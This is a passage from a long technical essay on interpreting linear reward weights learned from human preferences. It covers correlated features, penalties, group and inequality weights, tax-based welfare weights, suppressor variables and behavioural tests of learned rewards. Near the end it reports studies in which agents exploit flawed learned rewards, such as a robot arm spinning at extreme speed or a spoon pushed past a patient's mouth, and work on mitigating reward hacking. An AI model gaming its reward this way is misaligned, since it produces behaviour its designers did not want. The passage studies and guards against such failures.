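Both studies tried a squared penalty. A strength of 0.1 removed most of the oscillation with little loss of accuracy, and the signs then tended to follow the single-feature associations. In the glass project, however, the weights changed chaotically as the penalty varied over several orders of magnitude, while accuracy stayed nearly constant. Choosing the penalty by predictive accuracy, the usual practice, therefore doesn't determine which weights to read. *The limits of interpretability* suggests also checking the variance inflation factor. Between very weak and very strong penalties, the largest factor is at most about 1/(4α), so a strength of 0.025 brings it down to 10. This makes the weights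 stable, but many penalties meet that threshold and give different weights.

The glass project also used the lasso to shorten the feature list. A model with 10 features reached a correlation of 0.74 with the true values, and one with 5 features reached 0.61. Several of the short models still contained two features whose correlation with each other was 0.99, so the lasso can't be relied on to remove near-duplicates.

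Another remedy was to replace the features with principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of them. Five components reached a correlation of about 0.7, but each mixed so many of the 276 features that most of the components had no clear meaning. The component with the most variance was almost unrelated to the particles' movement. A list of 60 features that physicists had designed around known properties did much better. The full list reached 0.86, and just two principal components computed from it reached 0.81. This suggests that a reward designer would gain more from working on a short list of distinct features than from a clever fitting method. *The limits of interpretability* also concludes that selecting features is the key step, but leaves open which selection method is best.

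Sharma and colleagues assume that physically similar features should have weights of the same sign and similar size. This is reasonable for averages taken over two nearly equal distances, but not always for preferences. Detail and length are strongly correlated, yet people may like one and dislike the other. A penalty that makes their weights similar would hide a real preference for concise answers. Before smoothing away opposite signs, an analyst should ask whether someone could sensibly want more of one feature and less of the other, and whether the data contain enough pairs in which the two features did not change together.

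## Judge a negative weight on a group or on inequality

A negative weight on a group is evidence that somebody meant to treat the group worse only if it reflects how the decision-makers value that group. In the clinic example, the officials' choices gave R = 0.8·N + 1.0·S, and an analyst who used the total and North as features reported the same reward as 1.0·T − 0.2·N. The −0.2 could reflect how the officials value North patients, but it could also come from the analyst's choice of features, another difference between the districts, a false belief about the patients, or a rule the officials had to follow.

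### A penalty on North or a penalty on the gap

Suppose North was served at least as much as South in every division that the officials compared. The gap G = |N − S| is then just N − S, and

0.9·T − 0.1·G = 0.9·(N + S) − 0.1·(N − S) = 0.8·N + 1.0·S

An analyst who picked T and G as features would report that the officials dislike inequality, while one who picked T and N would report a penalty on North. Both formulas give every division in the data the same score.

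A division with South ahead can separate them:

| Division | 1.0·T − 0.2·N | 0.9·T − 0.1·G |
|---|---|---|
| N 40, S 60 | 92 | 88 |
| N 50, S 50 | 90 | 90 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, officials who value North patients less would pick the 40–60 division 88 per cent of the time, and officials who dislike the gap would pick it 12 per cent of the time. Officials could also have both motives. The formula 0.95·T − 0.1·N − 0.05·G matches all the old data too, and it gives both divisions a score of 90, so officials with that reward would choose each half the time. If officials face this choice enough times, how often they pick 40–60 shows how much of the −0.2 comes from valuing North patients less and how much from disliking the gap.

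Some descriptions of a reward fit every possible choice equally well because they describe the same function. The gap G equals the total T minus twice the smaller of N and S, so 0.9·T − 0.1·G is the same function as 0.8·T + 0.2·min(N, S). One could therefore describe officials as penalising inequality or as giving extra credit for patients in whichever district gets less. Officials with this reward would not turn North patients away just to close the gap, though the first description may suggest that they would. When North is ahead, serving one fewer North patient lowers the reward by 0.8. Turning patients away would raise it only if the penalty on the gap were larger than the weight on the total.

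### Envy, guilt and altruism

Economists face the same ambiguity when they study how people share money. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a model that divides the gap between two people into two features, one for being behind and one for being ahead. If x is a person's own payoff and y is the other person's, the model is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, describe α and β as simple models of envy and guilt. For a person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the formula simplifies to 1.5·x − 0.5·y when the person is behind and 0.75·x + 0.25·y when the person is ahead. An experimenter who only put this person behind would find a weight of −0.5 on the other's payoff and might call it spite, while one who only put them ahead would find +0.25 and might call it altruism.

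Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) point out in *Inferring Hidden Motives* that adding a comparison term −α·(x − y) to a formula with weights w1 and w2 on the two payoffs gives (w1 − α)·x + (w2 + α)·y. Changing w1 and w2 can therefore cancel any change in α. The algebra is the same as in the clinic. Separate terms for envy and guilt remove the ambiguity, provided the data include both cases where x is greater than y and cases where x is less than y.

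The choices also have to distinguish altruism from a dislike of gaps. Many experiments ask people to divide a fixed sum. If there are 10 points to share, moving from 8–2 to 6–4 gives the other person two more points and narrows the gap by four, so an altruist and someone who dislikes gaps might both do it. A choice between 3–3 and 3–5 separates them, because the altruist would pick 3–5 and the person who dislikes gaps would pick 3–3. Stanley and colleagues had 73 undergraduates make choices with payoffs drawn at random from 1 to 5, which covers both kinds of case. They compared 526 formulas, using a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters.

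The best formula had separate terms for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and exponents that allowed nonlinear effects. The Fehr–Schmidt formula, which has no altruism term, came 292nd. Removing altruism from the best formula worsened its score by about 442 points, and merging envy with guilt worsened it by about 233. A difference of 10 is decisive by the paper's standard.

The average weights were 0.68 for self-interest, 0.05 for altruism, 0.02 for envy and 0.26 for guilt. Fehr and Schmidt had argued that envy is stronger than guilt, though Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Stanley and colleagues explain their result by substitution between the terms. Strong self-interest already accounts for most choices that envy could explain, while weak altruism leaves the guilt term to account for help given to people who have less. They suggest that "conditional altruism"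 may be a better name for the guilt term. To check the result, they compared two simpler models, one with more envy and one with more guilt, across a range of weights on self-interest and altruism. Which motive looked stronger depended on those weights. The guilt-heavy model fitted the data better when self-interest was high and altruism low, and the envy-heavy model fitted better in the opposite case.

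Stanley and colleagues are less careful with negative weights. They interpret a negative weight on altruism, which a third of the participants had, as a sign of sadism or spite. But participants knew they might meet the same person again, so some may have been punishing or competing strategically, as Stanley and colleagues acknowledge. Noise could also have made some weights negative. In simulations, the fit recovered altruism weights well (a correlation of 0.86 with the true values), but the simulated weights were spread over the whole permitted range, while the participants' weights clustered near zero, where a small error can change the sign.

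### Rival explanations of a negative group weight

If the choice between 40–60 and 50–50 shows that the officials' −0.2 belongs to North, at least five explanations are still possible, and they require different evidence.

| Explanation | How it could arise in the clinic | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment to a total | T counts visits, and North patients make 1.25 visits each to South's one. Officials value every patient at 1, so the fit gives 1.0·T − 0.25·N. | Replace T with the number of patients in each district. The two weights become equal. |
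| Proxy for need or cost | A North appointment takes 60 minutes and a South one 40. Officials value each patient at 1.4 and subtract 0.01 per minute, which gives 0.8 and 1.0. | Add minutes to the model, using divisions in which appointment length varies within each district. |
| Mistaken belief | Officials value every treated patient at 1 but wrongly believe that a fifth of North patients miss their appointments. | Ask officials for their estimates, show them the attendance records and repeat the choices. |
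| Constraint | North's building holds 40 patients, so planners' records never show more. | Look for divisions bunched at 40, and ask what planners would do with a larger building. |
| Real disfavour | Officials value a North patient at 0.8 and an otherwise identical South patient at 1.0. | Swap the names of the districts on plans that state need, cost and attendance. |

Beliefs are particularly hard to separate from values. The weight on a North appointment is the value of treating a North patient multiplied by the officials' estimate of the chance that the patient turns up. The weight is 0.8 whether the value is 1.0 and the chance is 0.8 or the value is 0.8 and the chance is 1.0, so choices alone reveal only the product. Economists call unequal treatment statistical discrimination when it is based on beliefs about a group's average, and taste-based discrimination when it comes from dislike.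 A mistaken belief may itself reflect prejudice, since officials may have been readier to believe something bad about North than about South.

Swapping the names is a strong test because everything else about the plan stays the same. If officials preferred the 40–60 division with fewer North patients, and still prefer fewer North patients when the names are reversed, the name is influencing them. But the name can influence them through their beliefs about the group. If the plans do not mention attendance, officials may assume that North patients miss appointments. Stating the attendance rate prevents this only if officials trust the figure.

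Several explanations can be true at once. Adding urgency to the model might shrink the difference between the districts from 0.2 to 0.08. It would be wrong to call the remaining 0.08 the amount of disfavour, because another missing feature could explain it or could be masking a larger amount of disfavour.

Pooling many officials' choices in one fit can also hide differences between the officials. If half of them value a North patient at 1.0 and the other half at 0.6, the pooled weight will be around 0.8, which matches none of them. Analysts should therefore fit each official separately where there are enough choices. Even a clear result for one official shows only a pattern in that person's choices. To establish whether the official knew about the pattern or intended it, an investigator needs other evidence, such as minutes, instructions or the official's reaction to seeing it.

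### Which variables to control for

Researchers who test for discrimination often fit a model of decisions using an indicator for the group and other variables, called controls. They then treat the weight on the group as the amount of unequal treatment. That weight depends heavily on which controls they include. Omitting a legitimate reason for a decision can produce a nonzero weight on the group even when nobody treated the groups unequally, and including a control that is itself a product of unequal treatment can hide unequal treatment that did occur.

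The urgent cases in the clinic could illustrate either mistake. More of South's patients were urgent (60 per cent against 20), and the weight on N went to about zero once the model included urgency.

But the urgency marks may be wrong. Suppose a clerk marks the files, and doctors who later examine the patients find that 40 per cent are urgent in each district. At 0.7 per patient and 0.5 more per urgent case, correct marks would have made the average patient worth 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9 in both districts. The whole difference of 0.2 then comes from the clerk's errors, yet there is no difference in a model that controls for the marks. The officials' choices are the same whether the clerk was right or wrong, so we cannot tell from the fit which model to use.

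The right controls depend on whose conduct the analyst is judging. To judge the officials, who saw only the files, the analyst should control for the clerk's marks. To judge the clinic's whole process, the analyst should control for the doctors' findings instead. Reporting both results would show where the inequality enters. A test of the officials should also exclude facts they did not have, because those facts cannot have been their reasons.

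Controls that stand in for the group need similar care. If nearly all North patients travel more than 10 kilometres and nearly all South patients travel less, a control for long journeys will absorb most of the weight on North. The control may be reasonable if long journeys make treatment less effective. But someone could also use it to disfavour North without mentioning the district, so a zero weight on the group does not prove good intentions.

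### Welfare weights inferred from tax systems

Economists have tried to infer governments' values from their tax schedules. In optimal tax theory, they start from how much a government values an extra euro for people at each income, and work out the best tax schedule. In the inverse method, they assume that the existing schedule is already the best one and work backwards to those values, called social welfare weights. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, with a tax system in place of a demonstrator's behaviour. A weight of 1 means that the government values an extra euro for a person as much as a euro of public money. A negative weight means that the government counts that person's gain as a loss.

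The weight on top earners shows what the method depends on. A formula in Bastani and Lundberg (2017), in *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, reduces at the top of the income distribution to

g = 1 − a·e·t / (1 − t)

Here t is the top marginal tax rate and a measures how quickly the number of people falls as income rises. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people raise their income when the share they keep of each extra euro rises by 1 per cent. For an invented country with t = 60 per cent and a = 2, the weight on top earners depends on e as follows:

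| Elasticity | Weight on top earners |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |

The tax rate is the same in every row. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 50 per cent rate would raise the most revenue, so a 60 per cent rate costs both the rich and the treasury money. A government that knew this and still chose 60 per cent would seem to want the rich to have less as an end in itself. But a government that believed the elasticity was 0.2 would expect the higher rate to raise more revenue, and could choose it while giving the rich a positive weight.

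An early real case comes from France, where Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, combined a 1995 household survey with a computer model of French taxes and benefits. When they counted only income taxes and the benefits people receive without having paid contributions, the weights were positive at elasticities of 0.1 and 0.5. They then added health insurance contributions, because everyone gets roughly the same cover while higher earners pay more. The weights on about the richest 5 per cent of single workers then became negative at an elasticity of 0.5 but stayed positive at 0.1. The sign changed at an elasticity of about 0.35 with the health contributions and about 0.75 without them.

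The result also depended on the number of very high earners, which surveys measure poorly. With an earlier estimate by the economist Thomas Piketty and an elasticity of 0.5, weights at the top would be negative only if the tax rate exceeded 58.8 per cent, and the highest rate in the sample was 57 per cent. With the French statistics institute's estimates from tax returns, the limit was about 50 per cent, so the weights were negative.

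Bourguignon and Spadaro offer three explanations. The French authorities may have believed that taxes have little effect on work, they may really have put a negative value on gains to the rich, or they may not have been optimising. They consider the last two most likely, and add that tax schedules may result from political forces and practical constraints. We can't tell from the calculation alone which explanation is right.

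Evidence about politicians' beliefs can narrow the choice of explanation. For Sweden between 1971 and 2012, Bastani and Lundberg found negative weights on the top tenth of earners in every year at their benchmark elasticity of 0.2. At a lower elasticity, the weights were positive in the later years. They argue that the weights can't be read as politicians' preferences without knowing what politicians believed the elasticity was, and they searched government reports for evidence of this. The reports suggested a figure close to 0.2, which makes it less convincing to explain Sweden's negative weights by a belief that the elasticity was low. Still, politicians may have had a different figure in mind when they voted.

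The main Dutch political parties submit detailed tax plans to a government research bureau before elections. In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) used four parties' plans for the 2002 election to infer the weight each party placed on different income groups. In the main analysis, the weights on the rich were slightly below zero, but they would not be negative if the elasticity at the top were lower. The parties also gave more weight to people with middle incomes than to the poor, and this result held at every elasticity tested.

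The four parties ranged from socialists to conservative liberals, yet their weights hardly differed from one another or from those implied by the existing tax system. Hostility to the rich is therefore unlikely to explain the negative values, since a party that campaigned for free markets would have to be about as hostile as the others. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the political process explains them better, for example because parties compete for middle-income voters and are reluctant to change the existing system. They use the term "political weights" because the numbers reflect vote-seeking and coalition bargaining as well as views about who deserves money.

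In the United States, the puzzle is that the weights on the rich look too high. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, found that from 1987 to 2010 tax rates on high earners were much lower than standard theory recommends. They cite a calculation by Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez for a top rate of 42.5 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.25, that rate is optimal only if an extra dollar for a very high earner is worth 0.72 dollars of public money. If the extra dollar is worth almost nothing, as economists usually assume, the elasticity would have to be 0.9 for the rate to be optimal, far above most estimates.

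Lockwood and Weinzierl present this as a three-way dilemma. At most two of the following statements can be true:

- The inferred weights reflect what the public wants, despite the flaws of the political system.
- The public's view of how strongly taxes discourage earning is within the usual range of estimates.
- The public gives very little weight to extra money for the highest earners.

Lockwood and Weinzierl looked for evidence on which statement fails. Official estimates of the elasticity were small and stable throughout the period, but they found no data on what the public believed about it. In surveys, most Americans said that high earners should pay more, and only a minority thought the average citizen influenced policy, which casts doubt on the first statement. But in their own new survey, the answers seemed to depend on what information people received, so Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude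 that existing data cannot settle the question.

The implied judgements also changed over time. Before the 1986 tax reform, either the weights on high earners or the perceived cost of taxing them appears to have been much lower. Americans may have changed their minds, or the reform may have corrected a tax code that had never matched their views.

### Unequal effects without unequal intent

However, intent may not matter much to the people affected. A reward can treat groups unequally regardless of intent, and a small difference in weights can produce a very large difference in treatment.

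Suppose 100 patients are waiting in each district, the clinic can serve 100 in total, and an agent divides the capacity to get the highest reward. Under R = 0.8·N + 1.0·S, it gives every place to South for a reward of 100, while an even split would score 90. A North weight of 0.99 would lead to the same division, because with a linear reward and no other limits, the district with the higher weight gets every place, however small the difference. If the officials sometimes chose the division with the lower score, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they did not behave like this agent.

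The formula 0.9·T − 0.1·G would lead the agent to serve 50 patients from each district. Both formulas matched the officials' choices equally well, so the analyst's decision about how to write the reward determines whether the agent serves the districts equally or excludes North completely.

Equal weights do not guarantee equal treatment. If the reward is N + S, and a North appointment takes 60 minutes while a South one takes 40, an agent with 4,000 minutes of staff time will serve 100 South patients and no North patients. US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is deliberately treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, the unequal effect of a rule that looks neutral. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate.

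Since the weights do not show the size of the effect, somebody has to measure it directly:

1. List the capacities, waiting lists and appointment lengths that the agent is likely to face.
2. Work out how it would divide the capacity in each case.
3. Divide the number of patients served in each district by the number waiting, both for all patients and for patients with the same medical need.
4. Repeat the calculation with equal weights on the two districts. Any inequality that remains comes from costs, demand or other features of the reward.

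An experiment by Hughes and colleagues shows why the environment has to be part of this measurement. They gave learning agents a reward with the Fehr–Schmidt terms and placed them in simple video games. In one game, five agents collected apples, which grew back faster where more apples were left, and agents could fine each other. Agents with a penalty for being behind the others fined those who took too many apples, and the group collected more as a result, even when only one of the five had the penalty. In another game, where apples grew only if somebody cleaned a polluted water supply, the same penalty did not increase cooperation, but a penalty for being ahead did.

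If the clinic's designers find that their agent would serve nobody from North, they can act before they know what the officials intended. They could require the agent to serve a minimum share of the patients waiting in each district, which limits the inequality whatever its cause. A lasting repair depends on the cause. An error in the count of patients calls for a new feature, and a false belief about attendance calls for correct figures. If the officials do value North patients less, the designers have to decide whether the agent should learn from those choices at all.

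## Test a reading before relying on it

Length has a weight of −0.21 in the reward for detail and length. Annotators may dislike long answers, length may be correcting an error in the measure of detail, or the minus sign may come from the sample or from the penalty. Four tests help decide between such readings. They range from one that needs only the weights and the training data to one that requires training an agent.

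### Print each weight beside its single-feature association

An analyst who has the training data can calculate how strongly each feature alone goes with being preferred. Someone who has only the weights and the covariances of the features can recover these associations with a transformation that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 for brain imaging. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* gives it as

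associations = covariance matrix of the features × weights

For pairwise choices, the matrix holds the covariances of the feature differences. With two standardised features it has 1 on the diagonal and r elsewhere, so r = 0.9 gives

- detail: 0.79 + 0.9 × (−0.21) = 0.60
- length: 0.9 × 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.50

These are the associations the weights came from. The transformation gives each feature's covariance with the fitted reward, not with the choices, but the two are equal in a least-squares fit without a penalty because the errors are uncorrelated with every feature. A logistic fit gives results in log-odds. The logistic weights for the same example, 2.5 and −0.67, become 1.9 and 1.6, which have the same ratio as 0.60 and 0.50.

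The transformed values are also much less sensitive to the penalty than the weights are:

| Fit | Weights on detail and length | Transformed values |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.79 and −0.21 | 0.60 and 0.50 |
| Squared penalty, 0.1 | 0.525 and 0.025 | 0.55 and 0.50 |
| Absolute penalty, 0.05 | 0.55 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.50 |

Opposite signs in the two columns are a reason to look for a correlated feature. A large weight beside an association near zero suggests a suppressor, a feature that gets its weight because it cancels an error in another feature. In the bullet-point example, the grader's score was true helpfulness plus the number of bullet points, and the weights were 1 on the score and −1 on the number of bullet points. If helpfulness and bullet points are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the grader's score has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with bullet points. The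 transformed values are then 2 − 1 = 1 for the grader's score and 1 − 1 = 0 for bullet points.

The comparison does not show which of the two numbers to believe. The +0.50 for length measures what annotators think of length no better than the −0.21 does, because most of the +0.50 comes from detail. The comparison also cannot reveal a feature that the model leaves out.

### The dispute over importance

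Researchers disagree about whether a suppressor counts as important, because its weight changes the score but the feature is not associated with what people prefer. A clinician who sees a large weight on age, as in the blood pressure example, may wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of disease. To prevent such misreadings, *Scrutinizing XAI* proposes counting a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

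Tools that explain a model's predictions often fail to meet this standard. For example, permutation importance shuffles a feature's values across the data and measures how much worse the predictions become. In the bullet-point example, the reward equals helpfulness exactly, so the error starts at zero. Shuffling the bullet points stops them from cancelling the grader's error, which raises the average squared error to 2. Shuffling the grader's score raises it to 4. So bullet points would appear half as important as the grader's score, even though no annotator cares about them.

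*Scrutinizing XAI* tested such tools on 100 data sets, each with 1,000 artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The upper left and lower left of each image carried information about its class. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, covered the upper left and upper right, so the pixels in the upper right were useful only for cancelling the distraction in the upper left. Linear classifiers reached nearly perfect accuracy when the signal was strongest. But permutation importance, SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values), LIME and several other tools assigned importance to the upper right. Permutation importance rated it above the lower left, where the signal was free of distraction. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect separation of informative from uninformative pixels, permutation importance and LIME levelled off at about 0.6, and the covariance transformation came close to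 1.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the same result algebraically for two features with correlated noise. Permutation importance, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations (which look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision) all give the suppressor some importance. Keeping only the top-ranked features does not fix this, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. The methods that gave the suppressor zero importance, including the covariance transformation, all use the correlations in the training data.

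A 2025 proposal extends the transformation to nonlinear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, call their method PatternLocal. It works in three steps:

1. Use a tool such as LIME to fit a linear approximation to the model around one case.
2. Give training examples more influence the closer they are to that case.
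3. Regress the features of those examples on the output of the linear approximation, which replaces its weights with covariances.

In a small example with two informative features and one suppressor, the local weights on the suppressor were usually not zero, but the covariances were zero. Gjølbye and colleagues also report that PatternLocal made fewer false attributions than other methods on benchmarks of artificial images and brain scans. It needs enough training examples near the case in question. A linear reward has the same weights everywhere, so the original transformation is sufficient. PatternLocal may be more useful for a reward such as ArmoRM, whose weights change with the prompt, though the benchmarks did not include reward models.

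The argument for requiring an association depends partly on how people will use the model. *Scrutinizing XAI* points out that nobody can change correlated features independently, so shuffling one of them reveals little about how the model behaves in normal use. This reasoning works well for a diagnostic model, because real patients will have the same correlations as the patients in the data. It is weaker for a reward, because an agent that optimises the reward may well change one feature without the other, for example by padding its answers.

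Requiring an association can also exclude a feature that people care about. Suppose annotators give detail a weight of 1 and length a weight of −0.9, and the correlation between detail and length is 0.9. The association for length is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, although the annotators dislike length. *Scrutinizing XAI* acknowledges that effects can cancel in this way but describes this as rather irrelevant in practice. Such cancellation may be more common in preference data, because people often accept something they dislike to get something they want, such as a longer answer for more detail or a higher price for better quality. An association near zero is therefore a reason to collect more evidence about a feature.

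### Refit the reward in several ways

Refitting costs only computing time. There are three useful ways to do it:

1. Draw a new data set of the same size from the original pairs, with replacement, and fit the reward again. Repeat this about 1,000 times and count how often each weight is positive.
2. Leave out each feature in turn.
3. Change the type and strength of the penalty.

If each annotator judged many pairs, the analyst should draw whole annotators at random instead of single pairs. One person's answers reflect the same habits, so drawing them separately makes the weights look more certain than they are.

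For the weight on length, the results would be roughly as follows, provided that the original estimate was close to −0.21:

| Refit | Weight on length |
|---|---|
| Resamples of 100 pairs | Negative in about 88 per cent |
| Resamples of 1,000 pairs | Negative in more than 99 per cent |
| Without detail | +0.50 |
| Squared penalty, 0.1 | +0.03 |
| Absolute penalty, 0.05 | 0 |

Combining these results into one percentage would be a mistake, because resampling tests whether chance could explain the minus sign, while the other refits show how much the sign depends on the feature list and the penalty.

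A weight's sign can also be stable across resamples and still mean nothing. In the clinic model with T, N and S, a weak squared penalty would give North a weight of about 0.2 in almost every resample, but leaving out S changes that weight to −0.2.

None of the refits can correct a systematic error in the choices, such as some annotators' habit of picking the longer answer.

### Collect choices that separate the features

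If two features nearly always change together, collecting new choices in which they change separately is more informative than collecting more choices like the old ones. The variance inflation factor in the example is 5.3, so 100 pairs in which detail and length are uncorrelated would determine the weights about as precisely as 530 of the original pairs, if the fit explained the same share of the choices.

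The most direct test is to have annotators choose between two equally detailed answers of different lengths. If the logistic weight on length is −0.67 and the answers differ by one standard deviation of length, annotators should choose the shorter one 66 per cent of the time. About 75 independent choices would give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this preference from indifference. The analyst will probably have to write pairs that differ this much, because two equally detailed answers in the original data typically differ in length by only 0.44 standard deviations. In the clinic case, a division with South ahead similarly distinguished a penalty on North from a penalty on the gap.

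A reward can rank pairs like those in its training data correctly and still rely on the wrong feature. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained rewards for simulated robots handling the larger of two cubes. For each task, the larger cube had the same colour in every training pair. A reward for picking up the larger cube, based on the Bradley–Terry model, ranked 98 per cent of new pairs correctly when the colours stayed the same, but only 54 per cent after the researchers swapped them. When the reward used camera images instead of measurements of the scene, the swap reduced accuracy from 83 to 17 per cent, so that reward had mostly learned to follow the colour. These rewards were neural networks, but a linear reward with features for size and colour would have the same problem.

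Holding the measured features fixed does not always show what people care about. If two answers get the same score from the grader and one has more bullet points, the one with fewer is more helpful, because less of its score comes from the bullets. Annotators would choose it for its helpfulness but would appear to dislike bullet points. A better test is to show annotators the same answer with and without bullets, so that its true helpfulness stays the same. Annotators who care only about helpfulness would choose each version half the time, as the reward predicts.

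Pairs constructed for a test can look unnatural, and people may judge them differently from ordinary ones. An annotator may object to obvious padding but not to the length of an ordinary long answer. It therefore helps to vary length in several ways, such as by adding examples, repeating points or using longer sentences.

### Optimise the reward and look at the behaviour

The test that takes the most work is to train an agent on the reward and compare its behavior with what people wanted. A reward can rank recorded options very accurately and still fail this test, because the agent may find options unlike any in the recordings.

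*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gave the first systematic account of this failure for rewards learned from preferences. The researchers used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a patient or scratches an itch. They used a known true reward to generate preferences for 52,326 pairs of trajectories, and the learned reward had all the information it needed. They then trained agents on the learned reward and on the true one.

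| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success of agents trained on it | Success of agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The unsuccessful agents earned more of the learned reward than the successful ones, so the fault was in the reward and not in the agents' training.

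Tien and colleagues' rewards were neural networks, but two of the faults could easily occur in a linear reward. In the feeding task, most recorded trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth was almost as good a guide as the distance between them. The learned reward favoured a low signed difference, and an agent could lower it further by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A reader of a linear reward could notice this problem from the feature's definition, since a signed difference, unlike a distance, can fall below zero.

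The other fault was a slight positive effect of joint speed in the reaching task. In the recordings, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward. The agent folded its arm and spun very fast, which earned a lot of learned reward because its speeds were far above those in the data. If a linear reward gives joint speed a weight of 0.01 and speeds in the training data range from 0 to 5, speed can change the score by at most 0.05 within that range, which looks negligible. But an agent that reaches a speed of 500 gains 5. An analyst should therefore multiply each weight by the range the agent can reach as well as by the range in the data.

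Tien and colleagues also tried removing features that had no role in the true reward. Performance in the reaching task improved almost steadily as they did so, but feeding did not improve, because the fault there lay in a feature that did matter. Errors in the preferences lowered the agents' performance even when the reward's accuracy stayed high, and one group of rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5 per cent. Hiding relevant information did the most damage. In a separate feeding experiment, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent when the reward model could not observe the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

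### A linear reward tested against human drivers

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, ran a behavioural test of the kind of linear reward that controllers for automated cars often use to predict what nearby drivers will do. They copied one with four features (speed, keeping to the lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions) and fitted separate weights to each of 5,581 lane changes that drones had filmed on German motorways.

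The fit failed for 2,302 of the lane changes. In 97 per cent of these cases, the procedure appeared to be pushing the weight on the speed feature above zero. That feature was the squared difference from the driver's desired speed, so a positive weight would mean that the driver preferred not to drive at that speed. But the researchers did not know the desired speeds, so they used each driver's highest recorded speed instead. A driver who accelerates to overtake spends most of the recording below that maximum, so a positive weight could easily result from how the feature was defined. Siebinga and colleagues also suggest that features of this kind may be unsuitable for real traffic.

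Each of the other 3,279 sets of weights controlled a simulated car in the situation it was learned from. Every human driver had changed lanes safely.

| Behaviour of the simulated car | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lane | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle in front | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

These were favourable conditions, because each simulated car was also given the future movements of all the surrounding vehicles. The cars that changed lane usually did so when they were closer to a collision than the human drivers had been, and those that stayed behind another vehicle tended to tailgate. Siebinga and colleagues warn against judging such models only by their average distance from the human path, because even a small error can put the car into a vehicle in the next lane. They recommend checking first whether the model chooses the right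 manoeuvre and then how it carries out that manoeuvre.

A failure of this kind could come from the weights, the features or the planner. The simulated cars planned only a fifth of a second ahead, so a longer planning horizon might have prevented some collisions even with the same weights. To tell these causes apart, an analyst can keep the weights and change the planner, or keep the planner and test the weights in situations where the best action is obvious.

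Different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, as in the household robot example, so success would not prove the weights right either. Good behaviour supports using the reward in similar conditions, but it is weak evidence about the values of the people behind the data.

### Stated reasons and worst-case rewards

Two methods from 2026 try to prevent these failures during training. Hwang and colleagues ask for a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a vector, and the method splits its description of each trajectory into a part along this vector and a remainder. It then trains the first part to explain the preference and discourages differences in the remainder from doing so.

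With training on two tasks, this method raised the accuracy for picking up the larger cube after the colour swap to 82 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a reward trained on the same tasks without reasons. When only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons, accuracy was still 78 per cent. In a version with four tasks, however, the method did worse on pulling the larger cube, reaching 86 per cent compared with 91 per cent for the reward without reasons. All the experiments took place in simulation, and a program generated the reasons. Real people may give vague reasons or be mistaken about why they chose something.

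With a linear reward, the analyst can use a simpler version and ask annotators which feature decided their choice. Hwang and colleagues mention that Peng and colleagues (2024) asked people why they preferred an example, using predefined features. If annotators who chose the shorter of two equally detailed answers often mention length, this supports reading the weight of −0.21 as a dislike of length.

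The other method is to treat the learned reward as only a proxy and prepare for the ways it could be wrong. A proxy can correlate strongly with the true reward in the data and still mislead an agent. In the detail-and-length data, for example, a reward for length alone has a correlation of 0.82 with the reward that uses both features, but padding an answer by one standard deviation raises the length reward by 1 and lowers the two-feature reward by 0.21.

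Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under some existing reference policy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. If the new policy visits only situations and actions that also occur under the reference policy, its improvement in true reward is at least

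r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the new policy's gain in proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Suppose m is 2 and χ² is 13, so the last square root is 3. With r = 0.9, the guaranteed improvement is 1.8 − 0.44 × 3 = 0.5. With r = 0.5, the formula gives 1 − 0.87 × 3 = −1.6, so the same policy could lower the true reward by up to 1.6 standard deviations.

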